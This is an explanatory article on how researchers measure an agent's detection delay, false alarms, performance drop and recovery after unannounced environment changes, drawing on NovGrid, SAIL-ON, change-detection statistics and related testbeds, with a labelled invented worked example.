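# Measuring detection delay, performance drop and recovery time after environment novelty

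## What is measured when an environment changes without warning

In research on artificial agents, a novelty is a sudden, unannounced change to an environment's objects, rules or dynamics while the agent's goal stays the same. Experimenters introduce the change partway through a test and measure how long the agent takes to notice it (the detection delay), how far its score falls (the performance drop) and how much more experience it needs before it acts well again (the recovery time). They also record the score at which the agent settles (the recovered level), because an agent can stop improving well below its original score.

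Most learning methods assume that the environment in use will behave like the environment in training, and most neural networks stop learning once their developers deploy them. Balloch's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, gives the example of KataGo, a strong Go program. Researchers found a strategy that beat it in 14 games out of 15, and the program did not adapt. Although the opponent changed rather than the rules of Go, the example shows that a system can perform very well under familiar conditions and have no way of responding to unfamiliar ones.

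### Episodes, scores and a door that needs a new key

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward rather than from being shown the correct action. An episode is one attempt at the task. The agent begins in a start state, acts until it reaches an end state or runs out of time, and then returns to the start. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The score is a number the experimenter chooses to measure performance, either for one episode or averaged over several. It is commonly the total reward or the share of attempts that reach the goal. A learning curve plots the score against the agent's experience.

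Researchers usually describe the environment itself as a Markov decision process. This has four parts:

- *S*, the set of states the environment can be in;
- *A*, the set of actions the agent can take;
- *R*, the reward function, which assigns a number to a state or to an action taken in a state;
- *P*, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action.

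"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The standard theory also assumes that *R* and *P* never change. A novelty breaks that assumption once, at the injection point, when the experimenter puts the change into effect. The agent acts in a process *M* until then and in a different process, *M′*, from then on.

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent must pass through a locked door to reach a green square. At first the yellow key opens the door, and the agent practises until its policy has settled. Then the yellow key stops working and the blue key opens the door instead. Using the yellow key at the door opens it in *M* but leaves it shut in *M′*, so the transition function has changed, while the goal is still the green square.

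NovGrid, the testbed Balloch and colleagues built around such cases, keeps the number of actions and the size and shape of the agent's observations fixed, although an action may have a new effect and the agent may meet states that never occurred before. It also keeps the same goal and reward, which makes the scores easier to interpret, because a fall in score after a change of goal might only mean that the agent was still pursuing the old goal competently. Balloch and colleagues define the environment as everything except the agent's decision-making, including its body, its sensors and the effects of its actions, so a sudden doubling of a robot's stride also counts as an environment change.

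The grid, including the two keys, looks the same after the rule changes, so the agent can learn of the change only by carrying the yellow key to the door and failing to open it. This first evidence may come some time after the novelty is injected, and no agent could detect the change before then.

### Noticing a change, identifying it and acting well again

Balloch divides research on novelty into detection (recognising that something has changed), characterization (working out what the change is) and adaptation (performing well under the new conditions). Balloch points out that an agent can adapt without explicitly detecting or characterizing the change, and so concentrates on adaptation, although one of the agents in the dissertation does include a novelty detector.

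The door example shows why experimenters who want to know about both detection and recovery have to measure each one. Suppose an agent keeps learning from reward after the change. Its trips with the yellow key earn nothing, an occasional trip with the blue key succeeds, and over many episodes its policy shifts towards the blue key. It has adapted, but no part of it registered that the rules were different, so there is no detection delay to measure. A second agent might raise an alarm at the first failed attempt and correctly conclude that the yellow key no longer works, but never try the blue one. It would detect the change quickly without recovering from it.

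An agent may also need no adaptation. Balloch distinguishes adaptable agents from robust ones, which trained on so many variations that a new one hardly affects them. Balloch and colleagues give the example of a goal that moves to another square. An agent that has always practised on randomly arranged grids may lose very little, because it never relied on the old location. Its learning curve looks like an instant recovery, though the agent has learned nothing since the change. To help tell robustness from adaptation, experimenters can measure a frozen score, which is the agent's score when it is not allowed to learn or revise anything after the change.

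Balloch and colleagues distinguish novelties, which change what the agent should expect from then on, from outliers, which are odd observations in a world that otherwise behaves as expected. If doors in the grid always open with the right key, a single failure is strong evidence of a new rule. But if they already jam one time in five, one failure is weak evidence and the agent has to wait for more. Some of its detection delay then comes from noise in the environment and would remain even if the agent weighed its evidence perfectly.

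### Barrier, shortcut and delta changes

Changes differ in what they do to the best available solution, and Balloch and colleagues sort them into three types accordingly. A barrier change makes the best solution longer: a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut change makes it shorter: a door that needed a key now opens without one. A delta change leaves the length as it was but requires different actions, as when the blue key replaces the yellow. (Their definition of delta says that the optima are "the same" before and after, but the key example only makes sense if this refers to length.)

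The classification describes how a change affects the task, which can differ from how it affects the agent's existing policy. Swapping the keys makes the task no harder for a new agent, but an experienced agent may fail every time until it begins to use the other key. The type of a change therefore does not by itself determine the size of the performance drop. Balloch also describes "nuisance" changes, which leave the best solution the same. If a wall in the grid changed colour, an agent would be correct to report the change but would have no reason to act differently.

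A shortcut may cause no drop in performance because the old solution still works. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and go through the door can keep fetching a key it no longer needs, and its score will stay the same. The agent misses a possible improvement, which a comparison of scores before and after the change cannot reveal. One of NovGrid's shortcuts, however, makes the agent move two squares per step instead of one, which shortens the best route but may also make the old policy harder to control.

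About three decades before NovGrid, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reported what amount to a barrier test and a shortcut test in small mazes. Sutton compared three versions of Dyna, a learner that builds a model of its world and practises on it between real steps. In the blocking experiment, the agents had a short path to the goal for 1,000 time steps. Sutton then closed that path, opened a longer one and ran the agents for another 2,000 steps, averaging the results over 50 runs. One version, Dyna-AHC, almost stopped earning rewards. The other two reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps.

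In the shortcut experiment, all three versions learned a long path over 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter path and left the long one intact. Two of the versions, including one that had coped with the blocked path, never found the shortcut and kept earning reward at exactly the same rate as before. The third, Dyna-Q+, found it. Dyna-Q+ received an exploration bonus proportional to the square root of the time since it had last tried a given action, so neglected actions gradually became attractive again. The bonus slightly reduced its reward while the maze was stable, and Sutton expected Dyna-Q+ to do worse than its counterpart without the bonus in a world that never changed.

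These mazes were tiny, with a handful of possible moves, and Sutton acknowledged how limited they were, but one counterexample is enough to establish the point about measurement. Anyone who judged the two unsuccessful agents by their performance drop would have called them unaffected, although they had missed the change altogether. Balloch later saw some agents in a grid world miss a shortcut in the same way, and suggested this may happen because nothing prompts an agent to explore when its performance hasn't dropped. For changes of this type, the score that a new agent can reach in the changed environment is a better baseline than the old score, and this comparison comes from an older field.

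### What the measures owe to transfer learning

Transfer learning studies whether experience with one task, the source, helps an agent learn another, the target. Taylor and Stone's (2009) survey, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describes five common measures of transfer, and most measures used in novelty research are recognisably derived from them.

| Measure in transfer learning | What it records | Main drawback, according to Taylor and Stone |
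|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | Improvement in the initial score on the target task | Ignores any learning on the target task |
| Asymptotic performance | Improvement in the final score | Convergence may be hard to recognise or take too long to reach |
| Total reward | Improvement in the area under the learning curve | Depends on how long the test runs |
| Transfer ratio | The gain in area, divided by the area without transfer | Changes if every episode earns a constant extra reward |
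| Time to threshold | Reduction in the learning time needed to reach a set score | Depends on a threshold that may be arbitrary |

The transfer ratio is the increase in area under the reward curve due to transfer, divided by the area without transfer. If the area is 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is (1,000 − 500) / 500 = 1.0. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ratio, but adding the same bonus to every episode lowers it, even if both agents behave exactly as before, because the difference stays at 500 while the divisor grows. Taylor and Stone conclude that no single measure captures the benefit of transfer and recommend reporting several. They add that none of the five measures supports comparisons between different domains.

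The score just after a change corresponds to the initial score on the target task in transfer learning, the recovered level corresponds to asymptotic performance, and recovery time corresponds to time to threshold. But Taylor and Stone compare a learner that has prior experience with one that has none, whereas novelty studies often compare an agent with its own earlier self. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. An agent that regains only part of its old score does poorly relative to its earlier performance, but if the change was a severe barrier, it may have reached the highest score the new environment allows. To find out, the experimenter needs a from-scratch control, a new agent that trains only in the changed environment.

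None of the five transfer measures corresponds to detection delay. Balloch observes that in most transfer research, either somebody knows the target task in advance or the agent gets a separate period of fine-tuning, so the agent does not have to detect a change. A transfer experiment may also pair tasks that have little to do with each other, while a novelty is always a specific change to the old environment, and much of what the agent knew should still hold.

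In continual learning, another neighbouring field, researchers also put an agent through a sequence of tasks, but after training it on each one, they test it on that task and all the earlier ones to see what it has forgotten. In novelty research, as Balloch and colleagues describe it, only performance in the present environment counts. Once the blue key opens the door, researchers don't penalise an agent for forgetting how to use the yellow one. A full recovery therefore doesn't show that the agent could cope if the old rule came back.

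### A worked example

All the later calculations use the following invented trial. A trial here means one test sequence of episodes, some before the change and some after it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the episode count restarts at the injection point.

| Agent | Before the change | Just after the change | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | 0.90 | 0.15 | Climbs in a straight line to 0.80 over 300 episodes, then stays there for 200 more |
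| Random agent | Not needed | 0.10 | Stays at 0.10 |
| Non-adapting baseline agent | 0.60 | 0.30 | Stays at 0.30 |
| From-scratch control | None, since it trains only in the changed environment | 0.10 | Climbs in a straight line to 0.85 over 500 episodes |

The tested agent can also signal that something has changed, and nobody tells it when to do so. The change first becomes observable in episode 3 after injection. The agent signals in episode 12, having given no signal before the change.

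The other agents serve as reference points. The random agent shows the score achievable without skill, which is also where the from-scratch control starts. The baseline agent scores lower than the tested agent before the change and higher just after it, which can easily happen when one policy depends more on the altered rule than another. The lines are straight for simplicity. Real learning curves are jagged and vary from run to run, so an experimenter would have to average over many trials before measuring any of these values.

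## Detection delay and false alarms

A detection delay is only informative alongside a false-alarm rate, because an agent that reported a change in every episode would have a delay of zero but would also report changes that never happened. The trade-off between the two is the subject of quickest change detection, a branch of statistics that began with industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Its central result is a formula for the shortest average delay that any detector could achieve for a given false-alarm rate.

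### The shortest delay an ideal detector can achieve

The theory starts with a sequence of observations, such as the success or failure of each episode. In the simplest version, the observations are independent and follow one probability distribution, *f*₀, before the change and another, *f*₁, from then on. After each observation, the detector either waits for the next one or raises an alarm.

Two averages describe how well it does. The mean time to false alarm, written γ, is the average number of observations before the detector gives an alarm when no change ever happens. The expected delay is the average number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the choice of when to give the alarm as an optimisation problem and proposed simple rules that are close to optimal when false alarms are rare. Halme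 and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, survey the work that followed and give the lower bound that Lorden and, later, Lai derived:

least expected delay ≈ ln γ / *D*

Here *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, a measure of how badly the old distribution accounts for the new data. When each observation is a success or a failure, and the success rate goes from *p* to *q*,

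*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same bound to language models and explains it in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change supplies *D* units of evidence on average, and a detector with a mean time to false alarm of γ needs ln γ units before it raises an alarm.

Suppose an experimenter tolerates one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, so that ln γ = 6.91, and the agent's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Then *D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511, and the minimum delay is 6.91 / 0.511, or about 14 episodes. If the success rate falls only to 0.8, the minimum delay is about 156 episodes.

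| Success rate after the change (0.9 before) | *D* | Least expected delay, in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.550 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 155.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | No finite delay |
| 0.95 | 0.017 | 413.5 |

An ideal detector would therefore take more than ten times as long to detect the smaller fall as the larger one. When two agents face different changes, one may detect its change sooner because that change is larger. The fourth row covers a shortcut that leaves the old solution working, as in Sutton's maze. There, even a perfect detector could not have detected the change from the rewards of the agents that missed the new path.

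*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") that approaches the bound as false alarms become rarer. It keeps a running total of evidence that never drops below zero. For a fall in success rate from 0.9 to 0.5, each failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the total and each success subtracts 0.59. While the success rate is still 0.9, successes tend to bring the total back towards zero. Once the rate falls to 0.5, the total rises by 0.51 per episode on average, and the detector raises the alarm when the total reaches 6.91. Five failures in a row are enough. For a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, each failure adds only 0.69, so the detector needs ten failures in a row or, more typically, a long stretch in which failures are slightly more frequent than they would be at 0.9.

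Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with one simulated run in which the mean of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With the threshold at 2, CUSUM raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. With the threshold at 1, it would have reacted sooner but would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

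Because the bound depends on the logarithm of γ, a much stricter limit on false alarms can add little delay. Reducing false alarms from one per 1,000 episodes to one per 10,000 adds 4.5 episodes to the minimum delay when the success rate falls to 0.5, but 52 when it falls only to 0.8.

The divergence also depends on which signal the detector monitors. For example, suppose the lock on the NovGrid door already jams one time in five. If the detector monitors only attempts with the yellow key, which all fail after the rule change, *D* = ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 and the minimum delay is 4.3 attempts. CUSUM with a threshold of 6.91 would raise the alarm on the fifth failure. A detector that monitored only total reward per episode could take much longer, because an agent can fail an episode for many other reasons.

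### Why a tested agent may take longer

The ideal detector knows both distributions in advance. Halme and Koivunen point out that people usually don't know exactly what the data will look like after a change. In a novelty experiment, the researchers deliberately keep this from the agent. An agent that takes longer than the bound may therefore have reasoned as well as it could with what it knew. The formula is also a limiting result that is accurate when false alarms are very rare, so at one per 1,000 episodes it is only an approximation.

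A learning agent also departs from the theory because its score distribution keeps changing after the environment changes. If the scores in the worked example are success rates, *D* shrinks from 1.55 to 0.04 as the tested agent recovers. When an agent adapts quickly, there is little time to detect the change from its own results.

Detection delay also depends on when the change is injected. Halme and Koivunen simulated four detectors, each set to average one false alarm per 1,000 observations, and varied when the change occurred. All four were slowest when it occurred at the first observation. Their running totals were certain to be far from the threshold at that point, but later in a run they may have drifted part of the way up by chance. Experimenters who always inject the change at the same point could therefore measure a different average delay from those who vary the timing, even with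 the same detector.

Comparisons between studies also depend on the unit in which researchers count false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses a rate per token, which differs from a rate per document by a factor of the document's length. Rates per step and per episode differ in the same way. If an episode has 50 steps, one false alarm per 1,000 steps means one every 20 episodes, and an agent with that rate would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm during 100 episodes of normal play.

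Verifying a low false-alarm rate takes many episodes. An agent that raises no alarm in the 100 episodes before a change could have a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 or one in 100. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, an experimenter would need about 3,000 change-free episodes with no alarms. Most novelty trials are far shorter, so experimenters need to pool many of them to get a meaningful false-alarm rate.

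### How SAIL-ON scores detection

Researchers who test agents rarely know the distributions that the bound requires, so they count signals instead. The most influential set of counts comes from SAIL-ON, a programme on novelty run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, in which evaluators injected changes that they had kept hidden from the agents' developers. An "instance" is whatever unit the agent has to label as normal or novel, such as an image or a game. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* defines three measures of detection:

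- M1 is the average number of misses in correctly detected trials. A miss is an instance after the change that the agent labels as normal.
- M2 is the percentage of trials that the agent detects correctly.
- M2.1 is the percentage of false-positive trials, in which the agent signals a change at least once before it happens.

Detection delay and false alarms apply when the agent has to notice the change itself (system detection). SAIL-ON also had a given-detection condition, in which the evaluators told the agent that a change had occurred, so there was no delay to measure.

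DARPA SAIL-ON describes M1 as the distance between the change and the agent's declaration of it, but the formula counts every miss after the change, including those after the first signal. Suppose an agent signals at the third instance after the change, labels the next ten as normal, and labels the rest as novel. It has 12 misses, but only two came before its first signal. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Metric API* has a separate function that counts the novel instances needed to reach the first correct signal. In this example, it would return three. Apart from whether they count the detecting instance itself, the two measures agree only if the agent labels no instances as normal after its first signal.

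The definition of a correctly detected trial also varies between sources. The formula in *Program Metrics* requires only a signal after the change, so a trial with an earlier false alarm can count as both correctly detected and false-positive. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning that uses the SAIL-ON measures, counts a trial as correctly detected only if the agent's first signal comes after the novel tasks have begun. The evaluators of SAIL-ON's Monopoly agents applied the same stricter rule, according to *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021).

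The detection rate depends heavily on how detection is defined. An agent that signals at every instance detects 100% of trials under the formula in *Program Metrics*, where only its false-positive percentage, also 100%, reveals the problem, but it detects none under the stricter rule. Statisticians faced the same choice. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak averaged the delay only over runs with no alarm before the change and limited false alarms through a separate requirement.

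Under the stricter rule, a longer period before the change gives the agent more chances to be disqualified by a false alarm. An agent with a one-in-100 chance of a false alarm in each game would spoil about 10% of trials if the change came after 10 games, and about 60% if it came after 90. Its percentage of correctly detected trials would differ greatly between the two schedules, even though it was equally able to recognise the change in both.

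Under this rule, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent correctly detected 75% to 90% of changes to attributes such as rents, 40% to 48% of new classes of object or action, and 32% to 52% of changes in representation, such as the positions of properties on the board. The evaluators had graded the changes as easy, medium or hard, but detection did not closely follow these grades. The agent detected 40% of the easy new classes and 48% of the hard ones. A combined score also doesn't separate missed changes from false alarms, so an agent that scored 32% might have missed most of the changes, or it might have noticed nearly all of them but given too many false alarms beforehand.

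### Averaging only over detected trials

M1 leaves out trials in which the agent never detected the change, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose two agents each face ten trials, with 100 instances after the change in every trial. Agent A detects the change in nine trials, with 20 misses in each. Agent B detects it in two, with three misses in each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
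| Trials detected | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| M1 (detected trials only) | 20 | 3 |
| Average misses, with undetected trials counted as 100 | 28 | 80.6 |

By M1 alone, B looks almost seven times as fast because M1 excludes trials in which every instance was missed. A had one such trial and B had eight. With those trials included, A averages (9 × 20 + 100) / 10 = 28 misses and B averages (2 × 3 + 8 × 100) / 10 = 80.6.

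B's low M1 may only mean that two of the changes were obvious. If B's developers made it more sensitive, so that it also detected three subtler changes with 30 misses each, its M1 would worsen from 3 to 19.2, even though it had become better at detecting changes.

SAIL-ON's evaluators also reported M2, so readers could see that B had missed most of the changes. M1 can mislead when quoted alone. Counting an undetected trial as 100 misses solves this problem but makes the average depend on the length of the trial. With 1,000 instances after the change, the same agents would average 118 and 800.6 misses. The median avoids this dependence. A's median is 20 misses, while B's median trial ends without a detection however long it runs, provided that B still doesn't notice the change.

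### Counting from the first observable sign

An experimenter can count the delay from the injection or from the first observable sign of the change. In the worked example, the tested agent signals in episode 12, so the delay is 11 episodes (1 to 11) if counted from the injection, or 9 episodes (3 to 11) if counted from episode 3, when the change becomes observable. *NovPhy* also counts the task in which the agent signals, which would make the delays 12 and 10. Definitions in the change-detection literature also differ by one, because Lorden included the observation at which the detector stops and Xie and colleagues subtract it.

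In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) define the delay error in an episode as the number of steps from when the change is first observable to when the detector reports it. The average delay error is the mean over all episodes in the changed environment. They trained agents in normal versions of Atari games, simulated robot tasks and a small grid world, then moved them to altered versions and recorded 300 episodes in each. The agents did not learn during these episodes, and every detector monitored the same policy, so differences between detectors were not due to the policy. The researchers measured false positives in the original environments.

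The paper compares three detectors. Its own detector, the "KL bound", flags a change when the agent's observations differ too much from its world model's predictions, and it needs no hand-tuned threshold. PP-Mare compares predicted and reconstructed images and needs a hand-tuned threshold. RIQN, an earlier method, applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of several models. The table gives some of the results, in steps.

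| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN | False-positive rate of RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one-armed player | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 | 0.17 |
| Freeway: invisible cars | 0.01 or less | 2.33 | 2.87 | 0.24 |
| Cart and pole: low noise | 24.1 | 61.3 | 3.67 | up to 0.68 |
| Cart and pole: high noise | 2.86 | 22.7 | 3.33 | up to 0.68 |
| Cart and pole: high damping | 25.0 | 94.5 | 1.66 | up to 0.68 |
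| Grid world: door removed | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.066 | 0.52 |

The KL bound had a false-positive rate of 0.01 or less in every environment that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested. RIQN detected some of the cart-and-pole changes much sooner than the KL bound, but they suggest that it may have been quicker because it allowed more false positives. This is reasonable, since a detector that raised an alarm at random on half of all steps would have an average delay of one step for any change, without using any information about the environment.

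The results for noise partly agree with the theory. When Zollicoffer and colleagues increased the noise, the KL bound's detection delay fell from 24.1 steps to 2.86 in the cart-and-pole task and from 17.6 to 1.48 in a walking task. Only the size of the change differed within each pair. PP-Mare, however, became slower in a humanoid robot task, with its delay rising from 157.0 steps at low noise to 258.5 at high noise. A larger change makes a shorter delay possible, but a detector that measures the wrong thing may not achieve it.

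Zollicoffer and colleagues exclude detectors that rely on falling reward. A performance drop can be a good measure of the damage but a slow way to detect novelty, because rewards can be many actions apart and even frequent rewards may take time to decline. In a dangerous setting, it may be too late to recover by the time the reward falls.

Measuring delay from when a novelty becomes observable requires the experimenter to decide when the first real evidence appears, which isn't always clear. In one of their grid worlds, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and counted only the agent's interactions with the fake goal as novel. The KL bound reached an accuracy of only 0.49. It also flagged an ordinary view near a door, which was possible in the original environment but which the trained agent had almost never seen. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose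 to 0.91. Zollicoffer and colleagues leave open whether novelty should be judged against the environment's rules, which would make the view a false alarm, or against the agent's experience, which would make it a genuine surprise.

Detection delay measured from when the change is injected includes the time the agent takes to encounter it, which matters to anyone who relies on the agent. Starting the count when the agent can first observe the change is fairer to the detector but ignores poor exploration. Reporting both measurements separates the delay in encountering the change from the delay in detecting it.

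### Declared detection and detection inferred from behaviour

All of these measures assume that the agent gives an explicit signal, but some evaluators infer detection from behaviour. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission, developed for SAIL-ON, in which a fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding missile launchers. In the novel version, the missiles have a longer range. The paper's scoring table marks the change as accurately detected if the agent wins or aborts the mission and as undetected if it fails.

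The outcome is easy to record, but it depends on both detection and the ability to respond. An agent that recognised the longer range but was shot down while turning back would count as having missed the change, while one whose usual route happened to stay out of range would count as having detected it. In Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly experiments, the agent met the criterion for correct detection in only 32% of trials with the hardest changes in representation, yet it won about 82% of its games, compared with 76% before any change. An evaluator who inferred detection from wins would have counted far more detections than the agent's signals supported.

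When an agent cannot signal that it has detected a change, its behaviour can still provide evidence of detection if the experimenter uses a more specific criterion than success, such as the first time the agent tries a different key. An agent that explores at random will sometimes meet this criterion by chance. The experimenter can estimate the false-alarm rate for inferred detection by applying the same criterion to episodes without a change.

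### Scores for single images and scores over time

Much research on novelty detection comes from computer vision, where the usual task is to label separate images as normal or novel. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset that lets researchers compare image scores with detection delays. It contains images and symbolic descriptions of the world recorded by an agent building a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft. Some episodes contain unfamiliar objects or altered conditions.

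A detector gives each image a novelty score, and the most common summary of its performance is the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but an agent must use a single threshold to decide whether to signal. In Feeney and colleagues' tests, NDCC had the best AUROC for single images, at 74.5%. With its threshold set to catch 95% of novel images, it also flagged 91% of normal ones. With the threshold set so that 80% of its alarms were correct, it caught fewer than 3% of novel images.

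Single-image scores also don't show when the agent first notices something. Feeney and colleagues therefore scored whole episodes for changes that affected play, and measured delay as the average number of frames before detection across all episodes with a novelty. Unlike M1, this average includes the episodes that are difficult for the detector. The table shows the results for two detectors, one using images and the other using the symbolic descriptions from the five previous frames.

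| | Image detector | Symbolic detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 81.6% | 81.5% |
| Delay when it catches 95% of novel episodes | 5.3 frames | 10.2 frames |
| Normal episodes correctly passed at that threshold | 31% | 12% |
| Delay when 95% of its alarms are correct | 14.4 frames | 32.9 frames |
| Novel episodes caught at that threshold | 66% | 5% |

The two detectors have practically equal AUROC, but the symbolic detector takes about twice as long to detect novelty at either threshold. Raising the threshold almost triples the image detector's delay, even though the detector and the episodes stay the same. At the lower threshold, the image detector's delay is 5.3 frames, but it raises false alarms in more than two-thirds of normal episodes.

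Single scores that combine misses, false alarms and delay are often flawed. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) set out nine properties that a score should have. For example, it should improve when a detector catches an anomaly it would otherwise have missed, gives fewer false alarms or gives the same alarm earlier. None of the 37 widely used metrics they examined had all nine properties. They propose two new metrics that satisfy every property and let the user adjust the balance between them. The user still has to decide how many false alarms an earlier detection is worth, which depends, for example, on whether a robot can stop safely. Wagner and colleagues studied temporary anomalies, so properties such as the penalty for repeated alarms don't carry over directly to a permanent change of rules.

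## How far performance falls and how much of it returns

In the worked example, the tested agent's score falls from 0.90 to 0.15 and then settles at 0.80. Published formulas give values from 0.05 to 2.67 for this same learning curve. The formulas differ mainly in their reference point, which may be the agent's own past performance, a random agent, or a baseline agent before or after the change.

The formulas come from NovGrid, *NovPhy*, SAIL-ON's documentation and three other papers. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid world in which agents gather materials and craft a pogo stick. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives a later account of SAIL-ON's measures that differs from the documentation in places. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) proposes related measures and tries them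 out on agents that play Angry Birds.

The table shows each formula applied to the worked example, with the tested agent's score just after the change, 0.15, used as its frozen score. The agent averages 0.475 during the 300-episode climb and 0.80 over the remaining 200 episodes, so its average over the 500 episodes after the change is 0.605. Parity is the value a formula gives when the agent matches that formula's reference point.

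| Measure | Formula | Worked example | Parity | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience (Balloch and colleagues) | Frozen score − random agent's score | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 | 0 | Higher |
| Resilience (Balloch) | Highest score before the change − frozen score | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 | 0 | Lower |
| Novelty impact (Goel and colleagues) | Score before − score immediately after | 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 | 0 | Lower |
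| One-shot adaptive performance (Balloch and colleagues) | Score after one episode in the changed environment | 0.152 | None | Higher |
| Recovered level (Balloch; Goel and colleagues; *NovPhy*) | Score once the agent has settled | 0.80 | None | Higher |
| Recovered level above random (Balloch and colleagues) | Recovered level − random agent's score | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0 | Higher |
| Area under the success curve (*NovPhy*) | Average score after the change | 0.605 | None | Higher |
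| Novelty reaction performance (DARPA SAIL-ON) | Agent's last 100 instances / baseline before | 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33 | 1 | Higher |
| Overall novelty reaction performance (Holder and colleagues) | Agent's average after / baseline before | 0.605 / 0.60 = 1.01 | 1 | Higher |
| Novelty reaction performance (Pinto and colleagues) | Agent's average after / (that average + baseline before) | 0.605 / 1.205 = 0.50 | 0.5 | Higher |
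| Overall performance task improvement (DARPA SAIL-ON; Holder and colleagues) | Agent's average after / (that average + baseline after) | 0.605 / 0.905 = 0.67 | 0.5 | Higher |
| Asymptotic performance task improvement (DARPA SAIL-ON) | Agent at the end / baseline at the end | 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.67 | 1 | Higher |
| The same measure as a share (Holder and colleagues; Pinto and colleagues) | Agent at the end / (agent + baseline at the end) | 0.80 / 1.10 = 0.73 | 0.5 | Higher |
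| Double-ended novelty reaction performance (Pinto and colleagues) | Agent at the end / (agent at the start + agent at the end), both after the change | 0.80 / 1.004 = 0.80 | 0.5 | Higher |

### Two opposite meanings of "resilience"

Balloch and colleagues defined resilience in 2022 by comparing a trained agent's frozen score with a random agent's score in the changed environment. Balloch later redefined it as the agent's highest score before the change minus its frozen score, so a high value is good under the first definition and bad under the second. The later figure of 0.75 means that the tested agent lost most of its score, but a reader who applied the 2022 definition would conclude that it had coped very well.

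The 2022 formula compares the old policy's score after the change with a random agent's. It doesn't include the score before the change, so it cannot measure a fall. An agent that dropped from 0.90 to 0.15 and one that dropped from 0.20 to 0.15 would both have a resilience of 0.05. Resilience can also be negative. After the key swap in NovGrid, an agent that always fetches the yellow key never gets through the door, while a random agent occasionally picks up the blue one.

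An agent's resilience can also fall when its performance does not. Balloch and colleagues point out that a shortcut may raise the random agent's score and leave a trained agent's score unchanged. Suppose a locked door becomes unlocked, so that the random agent succeeds 30% of the time instead of 10%. A trained agent that still scores 0.90 then has a resilience of 0.60 instead of 0.80.

The novelty impact measure used by Goel and colleagues has the same form as the later definition of resilience. They took the second score before the agents trained in the changed environment, so it is also a frozen score. If the agent keeps learning during evaluation, the result can only approximate a frozen score, because any average over several episodes will include some adaptation.

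Holder and colleagues describe "initial" versions of SAIL-ON's measures that cover the first 10% of instances after the change. In the worked example, that is 50 episodes, over which the tested agent averages 0.204, so its initial novelty reaction performance is 0.204 / 0.60 = 0.34. If the trial had continued for 3,000 episodes after the change, the first 10% would have included the whole 300-episode climb, and the figure would have been 0.79 even though the agent reacted in the same way. Measuring over a fixed number of episodes avoids this problem.

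One-shot adaptive performance uses a window of one episode of experience. It suits agents that can work out a new rule from one failure. The tested agent improves by about 0.002 per episode, so its one-shot score is practically the same as its frozen score. A single attempt often yields only a success or a failure, so the experimenter needs many trials to get a reliable average.

### The recovered level and the average on the way there

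Most versions of the measure give no reference point for the recovered level, so a reader cannot tell from 0.80 alone whether the agent has done well. *NovPhy*, which tests agents in a version of Angry Birds, uses the share of levels passed towards the end of the trial. An absolute score is easier to interpret there than in most testbeds, because the designers built every changed level so that an agent can pass it, but only by dealing with the change. A perfect score is therefore possible in principle. The designers also measured how well people did on the same tasks.

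Even so, a low recovered level in *NovPhy* could mean that the agent failed to adapt or that it was never much good at Angry Birds. Its designers treat good performance on normal levels as a precondition for testing adaptation. (As printed, their formula also adds up one more task than it divides by, so an agent that passed all of its last ten tasks would get 1.1 if someone implemented it literally.)

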